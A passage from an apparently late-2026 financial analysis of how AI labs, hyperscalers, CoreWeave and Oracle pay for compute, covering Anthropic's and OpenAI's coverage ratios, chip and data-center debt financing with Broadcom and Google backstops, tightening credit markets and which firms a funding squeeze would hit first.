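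The years after 2027 look riskier. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average $117 billion a year, which is 173% of Anthropic's current revenue. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, its cash would last until about the end of 2030. It could run out sooner, because Anthropic plans to take another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, which are not in the filing's table of obligations.

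### How a one-year mistake could bankrupt a lab

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he buys less compute than he hopes to need because a lab has to order capacity years before it knows what the capacity will earn. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. At a conference in December 2025, he said that Anthropic plans around growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, EconoTimes reports. This means he thinks the company has about a 90% chance of growing faster than it plans for.

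In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a lab could go bankrupt by misjudging its growth by a single year. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and he described buying compute on the assumption that this would continue. If he committed to $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company. The danger in that example comes more from the size of the shortfall than from the coverage ratio, which is 125% compared with Anthropic's present 104%. A lab might be able to cover a $26 billion shortfall from its savings, but it could hardly cover $200 billion every year.

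The danger depends on how fast the lab expected to grow. Suppose it plans for a coverage ratio of *c* and expects revenue to multiply by *g* each year. If revenue arrives a year late, the lab has the previous year's revenue but the full compute bill, so

actual ratio = *c* × *g*

A lab that planned for 60% and expected revenue to grow by half would end up at 90%. It would be short of money but could probably survive by cutting other costs. The ratio would be 180% if it had expected revenue to triple, and 600% if it had expected revenue to grow tenfold.

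Anthropic does not seem to have made this mistake for 2027. Revenue at the present rate would almost cover the coming year's compute bill, so a year without growth would be painful but affordable. It does need growth over the period up to 2030, when keeping the ratio at 60% would require revenue to average about $195 billion a year, nearly three times the current level. That target is modest given that Anthropic grew twelvefold in the past year, but it would be demanding if growth had just slowed sharply.

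### What OpenAI loses

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50% on the previous quarter and almost three times the figure a year earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes this as a rebound after slower growth. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said its business with companies doubled during the quarter and now brings in more than half of revenue.

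OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 the quarter before. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, which dilutes existing shareholders but uses no cash.

OpenAI's costs rose by about $4.1 billion in the quarter, to $20.9 billion, while its revenue rose by about $3.3 billion, so its total loss grew even though its loss per dollar of revenue fell. OpenAI will need outside money for as long as its costs keep rising by more dollars than its revenue. The table shows what different growth rates would mean for 2027, starting from the third quarter of 2026.

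| Change each quarter | Revenue in 2027 | Adjusted operating loss in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows 20%, costs grow 10% | $77 billion | $40 billion |
| No change in either | $40 billion | $44 billion |
| Both grow 10% | $56 billion | $61 billion |
| Both grow 20% | $77 billion | $84 billion |

The range is wide mainly because nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast its costs will grow. Costs rose by about 24% in the third quarter, so the bottom row is plausible. Even if costs stopped rising, revenue growing at 20% a quarter would only just catch up with them in the third quarter of 2027.

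An operating loss is also only a rough guide to how much cash a company needs. OpenAI may pay for some things before they show up as costs, such as deposits on data centers and equipment it buys, and for others afterward. If it spends heavily on its own data centers, it will need more cash than the table shows.

Revenue forecasts for OpenAI also deserve some caution. In October the company put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). A compute bill equal to the higher figure would be 140% of the lower one. The $50 billion is still well above four times third-quarter revenue, so sales were probably still growing in the autumn.

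OpenAI has not published a payment schedule like Anthropic's. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, OpenAI was telling investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. If that spending began in 2026, it would average $120 billion a year, well over twice the revenue rate OpenAI reported in October. Most of it presumably comes towards the end of the decade, as with Anthropic, and OpenAI could cut this target more easily than it could cut contracted spending.

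*OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that OpenAI had taken in about $11 billion of the round by the start of December and had extended it to find the rest. The $11 billion is roughly equal to OpenAI's operating loss over three months. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has put off any stock-market listing until 2027, so it cannot yet raise money from the public as Anthropic has.

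### Do the forecasts for 2027 hold up?

Sebastian Mallaby's warning about mid-2027 assumed that OpenAI would be burning as much as $40 billion a year by 2028. OpenAI already appears to be losing money faster than that. Its adjusted operating losses totaled $21 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 and are running at $44 billion a year.

OpenAI has also raised far more. In March 2026, it announced a funding round of $122 billion, although some investors were to pay in instalments or only after it met certain conditions. At its third-quarter rate, it would lose about $33 billion from October 2026 to the middle of 2027. It would therefore run out of money on Mallaby's schedule only if it had already spent most of the March money, or never received it, and then failed to raise much more. That seems unlikely, but it can't be ruled out because OpenAI has not published its cash balance.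 Mallaby was right that OpenAI would depend on investors, and it now needs more from them each year than he assumed.

In another forecast, OpenAI's committed compute spending peaks at more than 200% of revenue in 2027. With revenue of $77 billion, as in two rows of the table, compute would have to cost more than $154 billion that year. That is nearly twice OpenAI's current total costs, which are about $84 billion a year excluding pay in shares. OpenAI would owe the money only if the data centers opened on time.

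A ratio above 200% is therefore more plausible for the compute OpenAI has planned than for the compute it will pay for in 2027. But if revenue stalled at $50 billion, a compute bill of just over $100 billion would push the ratio above 200%. The bill could grow that large if OpenAI's spending keeps growing as it did last summer. A lab can survive a ratio that high for a year or two, but only while someone else is willing to pay the difference.

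## Could lenders and investors cover the gap?

Lenders and investors could probably cover what the industry plans to spend in 2027, though they charge more than they did at the start of 2026 and are warier of weak borrowers. The hyperscalers need to raise the most. If they spend $1.09 trillion in 2027 and their operating cash flow stays at its 2026 level, they will be about $383 billion short, before dividends and debt repayments. Goldman Sachs expects them to sell $440 billion of debt that year, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026), which would cover that shortfall if there are enough buyers.

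The best reason to think lenders or investors will cover the gap is Epoch AI's August study of how Anthropic pays for its expansion. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Nine months later, Epoch AI traced nearly that much debt behind the plan. Other companies had borrowed the money, and lenders had accepted Anthropic's promise of future rent as the main source of repayment.

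### Borrowing $34.5 billion for chips

Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years. AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose vehicle owned by Apollo's financing arm, borrowed $34.5 billion against that lease. It buys the systems, leases them to Anthropic and uses Anthropic's payments to repay its lenders. If the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the systems.

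The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, or just over $2 billion at a time, as the racks arrive. This keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The lenders have already committed the money for racks arriving in 2027, so a loss of confidence that year would threaten the next deal much more than this one.

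The debt comes in three classes, which carry different risks.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | Treasury yield plus 1 point | Yes | First |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes | First |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

Broadcom helps Google make the TPUs, so it gains when Anthropic uses more of them. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. After a sale, it pays

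min($29 billion, max(0, *A* − *S*))

where *A* is what the vehicle still owes the A1 and A2 lenders, *S* is what the racks sell for, and $29 billion is the reported cap. Suppose the vehicle owes the full $34.5 billion and the racks fetch $20 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders get the $20 billion from the sale and $10 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders get nothing. Even if the racks were worthless, the A1 and A2 lenders would lose only $1 billion between them, provided Broadcom could pay.

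### What Broadcom's promise is worth

The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders. On $24 billion, the difference is

0.0275 × $24 billion = $660 million a year

Epoch AI treats the 2.75 points as an upper bound on the value of the backstop, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders and would have accepted a lower rate for that reason alone. The saving will shrink as Anthropic's payments reduce the debt.

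Anthropic could easily have afforded an extra $660 million, which is about 1% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The backstop probably mattered more for the size of the financing. Investors lent $4.5 billion, or 13% of the total, without Broadcom's promise. This is evidence that some investors will take the risk of lending on Anthropic and its chips directly, but it does not show that they would have lent the other $30 billion on the same terms.

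Anthropic is in a much stronger position now. It had $249 billion after its stock-market listing, enough to buy all these racks seven times over, so in a future deal it could put up some of its own cash instead of using a guarantor.

### Five data centers and Google's credit

Project companies at five sites have borrowed $15.2 billion to construct buildings for the racks. The lenders committed this money before construction began.

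| Site | Developer | Power for computing | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |

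At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a building and its power works cost about $15.6 million per megawatt of computing equipment. By this rough estimate, lenders covered about half the cost at the first three sites and 85% at the other two, and the developers have to fund the rest.

Fluidstack rents all five sites, and Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

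Google's promise covers each lease only after it begins. Until then, the lenders are relying on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. They charge 7.75%, only 0.75 percentage points less than the B lenders charge for chips with no guarantor. Epoch AI suggests TeraWulf's lenders are worried about construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

### How far one lab's success carries

Epoch AI regards these deals as a good test of whether investors will lend against revenue that a lab has yet to earn, because much of the financing was arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. That argument fits the financing for the buildings better than the financing for the chips. Stefan Hepp, writing for Chicago Booth, dates the chip financing vehicle to June 2026. By May, Anthropic's annualized revenue already exceeded $47 billion, more than five times its level at the end of 2025. The chip lenders,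 who supplied about 70% of the debt, may have started negotiating earlier, but they signed after this growth.

Anthropic was also the fastest-growing large borrower in the industry, and its growth has since slowed. The study covers only deals that closed, so it cannot show how many others failed to find lenders. It shows that a very successful lab with strong partners could borrow on this scale in the first half of 2026, but it does not rule out that a lack of money will limit the industry.

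Hepp points out that Broadcom's credit depends on building AI chips, so its guarantee is weakest when lenders would need it. He compares the company to the bond insurers that failed lenders in 2008. Google should be a much safer guarantor because it has a large advertising business to fall back on. But Anthropic sold shares to both companies in November, so if Anthropic collapsed, each would lose a customer and an investment just as lenders asked it to pay.

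The guarantors would also have to guarantee far more than they have so far. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip financing as the first deal on a platform to support more than 20 gigawatts for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI through 2028. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts would require up to $700 billion. If Broadcom backed the same share as in that deal, 87%, it would guarantee about $600 billion. The amount guaranteed at any one time would be lower, because labs would have paid off part of the early leases before the last ones began. Even so, lenders would probably start to doubt Broadcom's guarantee long before it grew that large.

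Epoch AI, by contrast, expects more lenders to join in as they see the payments arrive, making later deals larger and cheaper. Both could happen if lenders grow more comfortable with Anthropic but less comfortable with Broadcom.

### Will customers pay enough?

Guarantees do not remove the need for someone to pay for the compute. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, doubt that customers will pay enough. The gap between spending and AI revenue, now nearly $1 trillion, has widened since October 2025, when they first called AI a bubble. When Bernstein and Cummings wrote in September 2026, investors had not yet lost patience, and AI shares had risen by more than 25% since that first warning.

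The gap alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because any fast expansion would produce one. Suppose a company buys $100 of machines in the first year, $200 in the second and $400 in the third, and every $100 of machines earns $30 a year for five years after running costs. After three years the company has spent $700 and earned $330, even though each machine will eventually return one and a half times its price.

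A better test is how much revenue the industry still needs. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) estimates that the hyperscalers need $13 trillion to $18 trillion over ten years. It also cites a comparison by Callum Williams of *The Economist*, in which several analysts independently reached similar answers. Companies will need an additional $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030, five or six times a generous estimate of what they make now. To grow that much in four years, revenue would have to rise by 50% to 57% a year, which is demanding for an industry of this size.

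Goldman Sachs is more hopeful about the eventual return, but its forecast of hyperscaler borrowing implies that the builders will depend heavily on outside money in 2027. The disagreement about that year is mostly over how long investors will wait for the return.

Hyperion and Anthropic's chip vehicle will both repay their lenders with income from long leases, so neither needs new loans in 2027. This supports Arun's view that the refinancing danger has receded. But Hepp counts about another $250 billion of project and data center loans that fall due much sooner than the hyperscalers' bonds. Those borrowers will have to refinance on whatever terms lenders offer at the time.

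### What lenders charged in late 2026

Lenders had already begun to ask for more from high-yield borrowers (companies rated below investment grade). The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* describes the concessions that CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data center for Meta, made to investors. CleanSpark sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 7.875% interest for 98.5 cents on the dollar and promised to repay the principal in instalments, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese account of that reporting. The discount cost CleanSpark only about $35 million, but a borrower with a tenant as strong as Meta would once not have needed to offer one.

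All four high-yield data center bonds sold since July went at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten, according to Morgan Stanley data. One of the four came from Zenith Arc, a developer backed by Fluidstack, which is building for the trading firm Jane Street. Campbell reports in *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* that Zenith Arc's debt lost value after the sale. No borrower had withdrawn a major deal by then. Connor Minnaar, a bond investor at Manulife, said that many companies cared more about opening capacity quickly than about borrowing costs.

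A borrower's interest rate is the yield on US Treasury bonds plus a *spread*, which compensates lenders for the risk of not getting paid. Both parts have risen. On 5 November, investment-grade AI bonds had an average spread of 1.48 percentage points, against 0.77 for the rest of the market, according to Bank of America figures cited by MarketWatch. Despite the extra cost, the hyperscalers borrowed $67 billion in roughly the two weeks before, bringing their total for the year to $296 billion, above the $250 billion that Goldman had forecast.

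Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, blamed part of the rise in Treasury yields on technology companies' bond sales. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, explains that the boom also pushes up interest rates more generally, because the spending and the rise in share prices that came with it added demand to an economy already at full employment with inflation above target. In his model, a collapse in AI construction and share prices would have roughly the opposite effect, so rates should fall. Data center builders would benefit only if their spreads rose by less than rates fell.

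An extra percentage point of interest is a modest cost for a lab with customers waiting. If debt pays for 90% of a $41 billion gigawatt, the extra point adds about $370 million a year, or 4% of the $8.5 billion annual cost of owning and running Epoch AI's model data center. It can hurt a developer much more if the developer agreed its rent before borrowing. 董 reports that financing costs have left some projects barely profitable.

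### When lenders run out of room

In the first week of November, Democrats won control of Congress, which made investors expect more oversight of data centers. Two days later, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion of market value. The most direct challenge to Epoch AI's argument came on 9 November, when Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported that some lenders had become reluctant to finance new deals, even with backing from companies such as Google and Anthropic.

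This could be a brief scare. Reuters relies on unnamed sources who described a change over a few days, and it does not identify any guaranteed deal that fell through. But Chris Poggi of Ropes & Gray, a lawyer who arranges such loans, told Reuters that debt investors' books "have become full", a problem that a recovery in share prices would not fix.

JPMorgan has $29 billion of loans in a property category that includes data centers. That category has grown from 8% to 12% of the bank's commercial property lending in three years. Banks limit how much they will lend to any one borrower, though they seldom publish the limits, and backstops can cause them to reach those limits sooner. For example, a bank can spread its risk by lending to ten data centers with ten unrelated tenants, but if Google guarantees the rent at all ten, the bank has one very large exposure to Google.

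The Korea Daily's *AI investment risk* (2026) likewise found banks scaling back data center loans and demanding higher rates in mid-November. Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that QTS, a data center operator that Blackstone owns, had planned to borrow about $800 million but settled for $300 million. Some investors wanted a higher yield, and Blackstone chose to borrow less instead of paying it. Others could lend little more because QTS had already borrowed from the same market several times.

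The neocloud Nebius dropped a plan for a high-yield bond in October but arranged a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup the same month. QTS could apparently have raised more money at a higher price, and Nebius found another lender, so neither company hit a hard limit on funding.

Bank of America expects AI-related borrowing from credit markets to rise by 31% to $685 billion in 2027, with private lenders supplying nearly all the increase. They would have to lend about $160 billion more than in 2026. Hepp estimates that all private credit in AI infrastructure totals only about $200 billion. The two figures may not cover quite the same loans, but the expected rise in private lending looks like the most doubtful part of the forecast.

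### Selling shares instead

While lenders hesitated, investors competed to buy Anthropic's shares. On 10 November, the company set out to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later, it raised the number to 956 million and the price to $83 (Anthropic, 2026). The original plan would have brought in about $68 billion at the middle of the price range, including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, but Anthropic received $91.6 billion.

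Orders for Anthropic's shares had reached nearly seven times the number on offer, even though the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 13% from its October peak, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). But the company went public at about $1.49 trillion, below the $2 trillion valuation investors had talked of over the summer.

Lenders and shareholders can react differently to the same company because they stand to gain different amounts. The B lenders behind Anthropic's chips can earn at most 8.5% a year and could lose everything. Shareholders could also lose everything, but their potential gains have no limit. A lab that lenders consider too risky may therefore still be able to sell shares.

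By 4 December, Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their offer price, valuing the company at about $2.2 trillion. At that price, it could raise about $108 billion by selling new shares equal to 5% of the company. That would nearly cover one year of compute payments at the average rate for late 2027 to 2030. If the share price halved, Anthropic would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount.

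OpenAI has had a much harder time. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and about a fifth below its own expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It had already cut the size and valuation of its funding round, which it is still struggling to fill, and it expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026.

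A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, OpenAI should get through 2027 without raising any more. If its revenue stays at $50 billion a year while its costs grow by 10% a quarter, it would lose about $67 billion in 2027, or about half of the reserve. If costs grow by 20% a quarter, it would lose about $112 billion and have very little left by the end of the year. In both cases it would still have money in the middle of 2027, when Sebastian Mallaby expected it to run out.

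Anthropic's success should help OpenAI's listing in 2027, but investors will want to see growth. The report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled helped push CoreWeave's shares down 12% in a day. Nvidia's fell 8%, though its chief executive had also just faced a difficult Senate hearing.

### What would turn tight money into a squeeze

Higher rates alone probably won't stop much construction, but a few events could make lenders refuse projects that customers would pay for.

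A large tenant could stop paying or find a way out of its lease. Oracle has already alarmed lenders by sending a force majeure notice to the developer of a data center in New Mexico after a delay in its power supply, claiming that events beyond Oracle's control excused it from its obligations. People close to the loan say Oracle would still owe the rent. If it managed to avoid paying, lenders would have reason to doubt similar leases. Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG, which had leading roles in about $63 billion of lending to Oracle's projects, have reportedly already become more cautious about data center loans.

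A guarantor could also pull out. If a rating agency downgraded Broadcom, or Broadcom decided it had promised enough, the next chip financing would need far more lenders like those who bought the B notes. Anthropic could use its own cash to reassure them, but OpenAI would find that harder because it is losing money quickly. Nvidia has also supported borrowers. In 2025, for example, it agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold capacity. Trouble at Nvidia would therefore affect neoclouds in much the same way.

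Private lenders might fail to raise the additional $160 billion, perhaps because their own investors had lost money. In Hepp's stress test, AI shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion and lenders lose $60 billion to $140 billion, or 6% to 13% of the debt he counts. A data center with a financially sound tenant can keep up its payments through such a crash. But private-credit funds would take most of the permanent losses and pass them on to pension plans, endowments and some insurers, the same investors the industry needs for its next round of loans.

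OpenAI's listing could fail, or raise much less than it needs. That would matter most late in 2027, after another year of losses. Lenders might turn down the companies building for OpenAI well before OpenAI itself ran out of money.

Some setbacks would reduce construction without causing a funding squeeze. In July, a Chinese lab released a free model that came close to the leading American ones, and Hepp warns that such competition could weaken demand for paid compute, leaving builders short of customers. New restrictions on data centers could even make borrowing easier for builders that still had permission, because fewer companies would be selling bonds to the same investors.

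## Who would be hit first, and who might gain?

If funding tightened in 2027, data center developers without tenants would run short of money first, and neoclouds such as CoreWeave would probably follow. Oracle would be next, because it has borrowed heavily to build data centers for OpenAI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could lose more dollars than any of these companies, but they could also afford to buy assets that the weaker ones were forced to sell.

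Which companies would be hit first depends on how much outside money each needs within a year, how much it must pay regardless of its revenue, and whether a stronger company has promised to support it.

| Company | Outside money needed within a year | Bills that do not shrink with revenue | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with no tenant | $2.6 billion for the building and power of a 200-megawatt campus | Few until it orders equipment | None |
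| CoreWeave | About $30 billion at its third-quarter pace | $11.0 billion of principal in 2027, plus about $3.4 billion of interest | Some from Nvidia and from customers that pay early |
| Oracle | About $42 billion in the year to May 2027 | $135 billion of debt and about $300 billion of leases and purchases, over many years | None |
| OpenAI | A loss of $40 billion to $85 billion in 2027, against a reported $130 billion in reserve | No published schedule | Investors, who have no duty to continue |
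| Anthropic | None | $70.7 billion by September 2027 | $249 billion of its own; Google and Broadcom on some leases |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Most of the $440 billion of debt that Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to sell in 2027 | Long leases and their own bonds | Large profits from other businesses |

### Developers without a tenant

A developer with no tenant has no rent to borrow against, so most such projects would never start, and the developer would lose what it had spent on land, permits and deposits for electrical equipment. As of October, lenders had not abandoned early projects. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, said investors were still comfortable financing projects further from completion but were "demanding more compensation for it", according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing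 Boom* (2026).

Hyperscalers could make things much worse for these developers. In *After the AI Crash*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) expects them to halt construction in a bust, especially of data centers they do not own. That seems right, because a hyperscaler can stop signing new leases at no cost, but it wastes money already spent if it abandons its own half-finished building.

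### CoreWeave, loan by loan

CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Its quarterly revenue had risen 168% in a year to $3.66 billion, and customers had signed contracts worth another $132.5 billion. But its operating income for the quarter was only $207 million, while it owed $846 million in interest.

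CoreWeave also spends far more on new equipment than it brings in. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, puts the gap at $7.5 billion for the quarter. Customers paid $2.1 billion in advance, more than the company's operating cash flow, so without those advances its operations would have used up cash.

According to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), CoreWeave puts its large contracts into separate subsidiaries, which borrow to buy the chips. The customer pays into the subsidiary's account, and the lenders take their instalments before the parent company gets anything. The parent pays for whatever the loans don't cover, which under the newest loan is at least 30% of the equipment. It also pays the interest on its own bonds, its debts to equipment suppliers, and its overheads.

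A subsidiary's borrowing costs depend heavily on its customers. These loans charge 2.25 to 13 percentage points above a benchmark overnight rate, and Meta's contracts reportedly secure the cheapest. Another loan covers 90% of the equipment cost for one class of customer, reportedly Microsoft, and 75% for the next, reportedly OpenAI (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*). On $10 billion of equipment, the parent would have to find $1 billion if the customer were Microsoft and $2.5 billion if it were OpenAI.

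Two of the older loans require repayments fast enough to keep expected contract income at 1.4 times the remaining debt payments, so that income could fall by about 29% before it failed to cover them. But if a customer shortens its contract or negotiates a lower price, at least one loan keeps its original repayment schedule unless the lenders agree to change it. The parent guarantees most of the loans, so it would have to cover any shortfall on those.

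The principal that CoreWeave must repay in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion in one quarter. Adding interest at the third-quarter rate brings the total to $14.4 billion, about a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. CoreWeave should earn much more in 2027 as new sites open, so this comparison makes its position look worse than it is. But Cape Fear Advisors estimates that $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion of the principal, or 43% to 62%, falls outside the subsidiaries' loans.

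The parent had been raising that sort of money by selling unsecured debt, which gives lenders no claim on particular assets. Such debt supplied $14.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of CoreWeave's net new borrowing. Phillips and Peck (2026) reported in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that in mid-October yields on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15% and its shares fell about 15.5% in a day. They could not identify a clear cause, though a high inflation figure had pushed up interest rates that morning.

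Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 12% of the amount insured per year that week. A rough way to turn this price into a yearly chance of default is

chance of default ≈ *s* / (1 − *R*)

where *s* is the yearly cost of insurance and *R* is the share that lenders expect to recover. If they expect to recover 40%, the chance is about 20% a year. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk.

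In November, CoreWeave's finance chief said it did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 "at current yields". On 7 December, CoreWeave announced more than $9.5 billion from other sources. *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) breaks this down into a loan of up to $4.35 billion against a Meta contract, $3 billion from Jane Street, more than $1.5 billion in advance from a new customer, and about $650 million from selling shares. Jane Street, which is also a CoreWeave customer, received securities that include a right to buy shares at $95.

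This is good evidence that a neocloud can keep going after the bond market has become too expensive, provided customers still want its machines. But the money would cover only about four months of spending at the third-quarter pace. Advance payments are also a kind of borrowing, since CoreWeave will have to provide the computing later without being paid again. CoreWeave looks less prepared for a fall in demand than for a shortage of credit, because customers would then have no reason to pay early, and it would lose that source of money just as lenders became nervous.

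### Oracle's dependence on OpenAI

The rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating in July to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) reports that S&P expected Oracle to run a free operating cash flow deficit of about $42 billion in the fiscal year to May 2027, nearly double its earlier forecast. S&P had raised its forecast of Oracle's capital expenditure from $60 billion to $95 billion, and most of the revenue from that spending will take years to arrive.

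OpenAI accounts for about 45% of the $664 billion that customers have contracted to pay Oracle, according to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026). That is about $300 billion, roughly what Oracle has promised to pay for leases and equipment. Oracle also has $135 billion of debt. If OpenAI paid late or used less than it had agreed to, Oracle would still owe its landlords and suppliers in full.

S&P's warning about OpenAI goes further, as 董 explains in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. If OpenAI failed, Oracle would be left with a lot of capacity and nobody to pay for it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large computing needs of their own, so they could use more of their spare machines themselves.

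One more downgrade would take Oracle's bonds out of investment grade, and funds that are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt would have to sell them. Dubitsky thinks the rating is already six notches too high. Koharki (2026) also disputes the rating in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*.

Market prices support a milder version of their view. In mid-November, insurance on Oracle's debt cost about 3% a year, up from less than 0.6% twelve months before. By the same formula, the implied chance of default rose from under 1% a year to about 5%. The increase is serious, but the implied risk is still only a quarter of what investors saw in CoreWeave in October.

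Oracle could run into trouble before OpenAI does. OpenAI can pay its bills from its reserve for a while, but Oracle needs to borrow now, and lenders may refuse because of what they fear OpenAI will do later.

### The labs

OpenAI's reserve should last through 2027 on most assumptions, but its shares are becoming harder to borrow against. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, sought a $10 billion loan against its OpenAI stake but had to settle for $6 billion because lenders struggled to value a private company, 董 reports. Anthropic is much safer for the next year or two, but a long slump would burden it more than OpenAI, because it has firm commitments of $901 billion while much of OpenAI's planned spending is only a target.

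xAI, Elon Musk's lab, has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, so it has a rocket and satellite business behind it. SpaceX also rents machines to Anthropic, but lenders are unlikely to give much weight to rent that can stop at 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left, xAI could use the machines to develop its own models, but SpaceX would have much less income to pay for running and replacing them.

Smaller labs usually owe less under long contracts, which helps them cut costs quickly. But they need to raise money more often and have little revenue to show investors. If OpenAI has trouble filling a $20 billion round, a lab without a popular product will find it much harder to raise money. Many smaller labs would probably sell themselves to a larger company or give up training frontier models.

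Chinese labs would feel little of this directly. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for AI from their other businesses, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and state-linked lenders support some of the country's data centers. American export controls on chips restrict these labs more than American interest rates do. They could catch up if their American rivals slowed, and their free models would hold down prices just when American labs needed revenue. But labs that rely on selling shares in Hong Kong would suffer if AI shares fell worldwide.

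### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

S&P rates Microsoft AAA, Alphabet (Google's parent) AA+ and Amazon AA, as Quirke notes. Meta is at AA-, six notches above Oracle.

These companies could skip a year of new data centers and still have highly profitable businesses, while CoreWeave needs new sites to earn the revenue that repays its loans. Meta has somewhat less room to slow down than the other three, because it has promised to protect Hyperion's lenders if it leaves the campus. Even so, all four would probably keep borrowing long after lenders had turned away most other builders.

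### If a large lab paid late

Suppose OpenAI told Oracle that it would pay $10 billion one year late. Oracle's expected shortfall would rise from $42 billion to $52 billion, and it would have to borrow the extra $10 billion just after lenders learned that its largest customer was short of money.

The lenders that financed Oracle's data centers would still be paid as long as Oracle paid its rent. But their loans would lose value, making new loans harder to get. The $18 billion loan for Oracle's New Mexico site already trades at about 90 cents on the dollar, according to Dubitsky. A buyer at that price who is fully repaid after five years earns about two percentage points a year more than the original lender. A developer seeking a new loan has to offer terms that compete with that return.

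Who pays next depends on the contracts. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Google and Broadcom would have to cover the leases they back. Oracle has no such backer. At CoreWeave, one loan has a "cash trap" that names OpenAI. Such clauses normally keep spare cash in the subsidiary when something goes wrong, instead of passing it to the parent. The subsidiary's lenders would be safer, but the parent would have less money for its own bonds and for the next data center. OpenAI's troubles could therefore hurt CoreWeave before CoreWeave had missed a payment to any lender.

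Chip makers would then lose orders. Each cancelled gigawatt would cut spending on computing equipment by about $28 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. Nvidia would also lose money on its customers, since it invested $2.0 billion in CoreWeave this year and has agreed to buy some of CoreWeave's unsold capacity.

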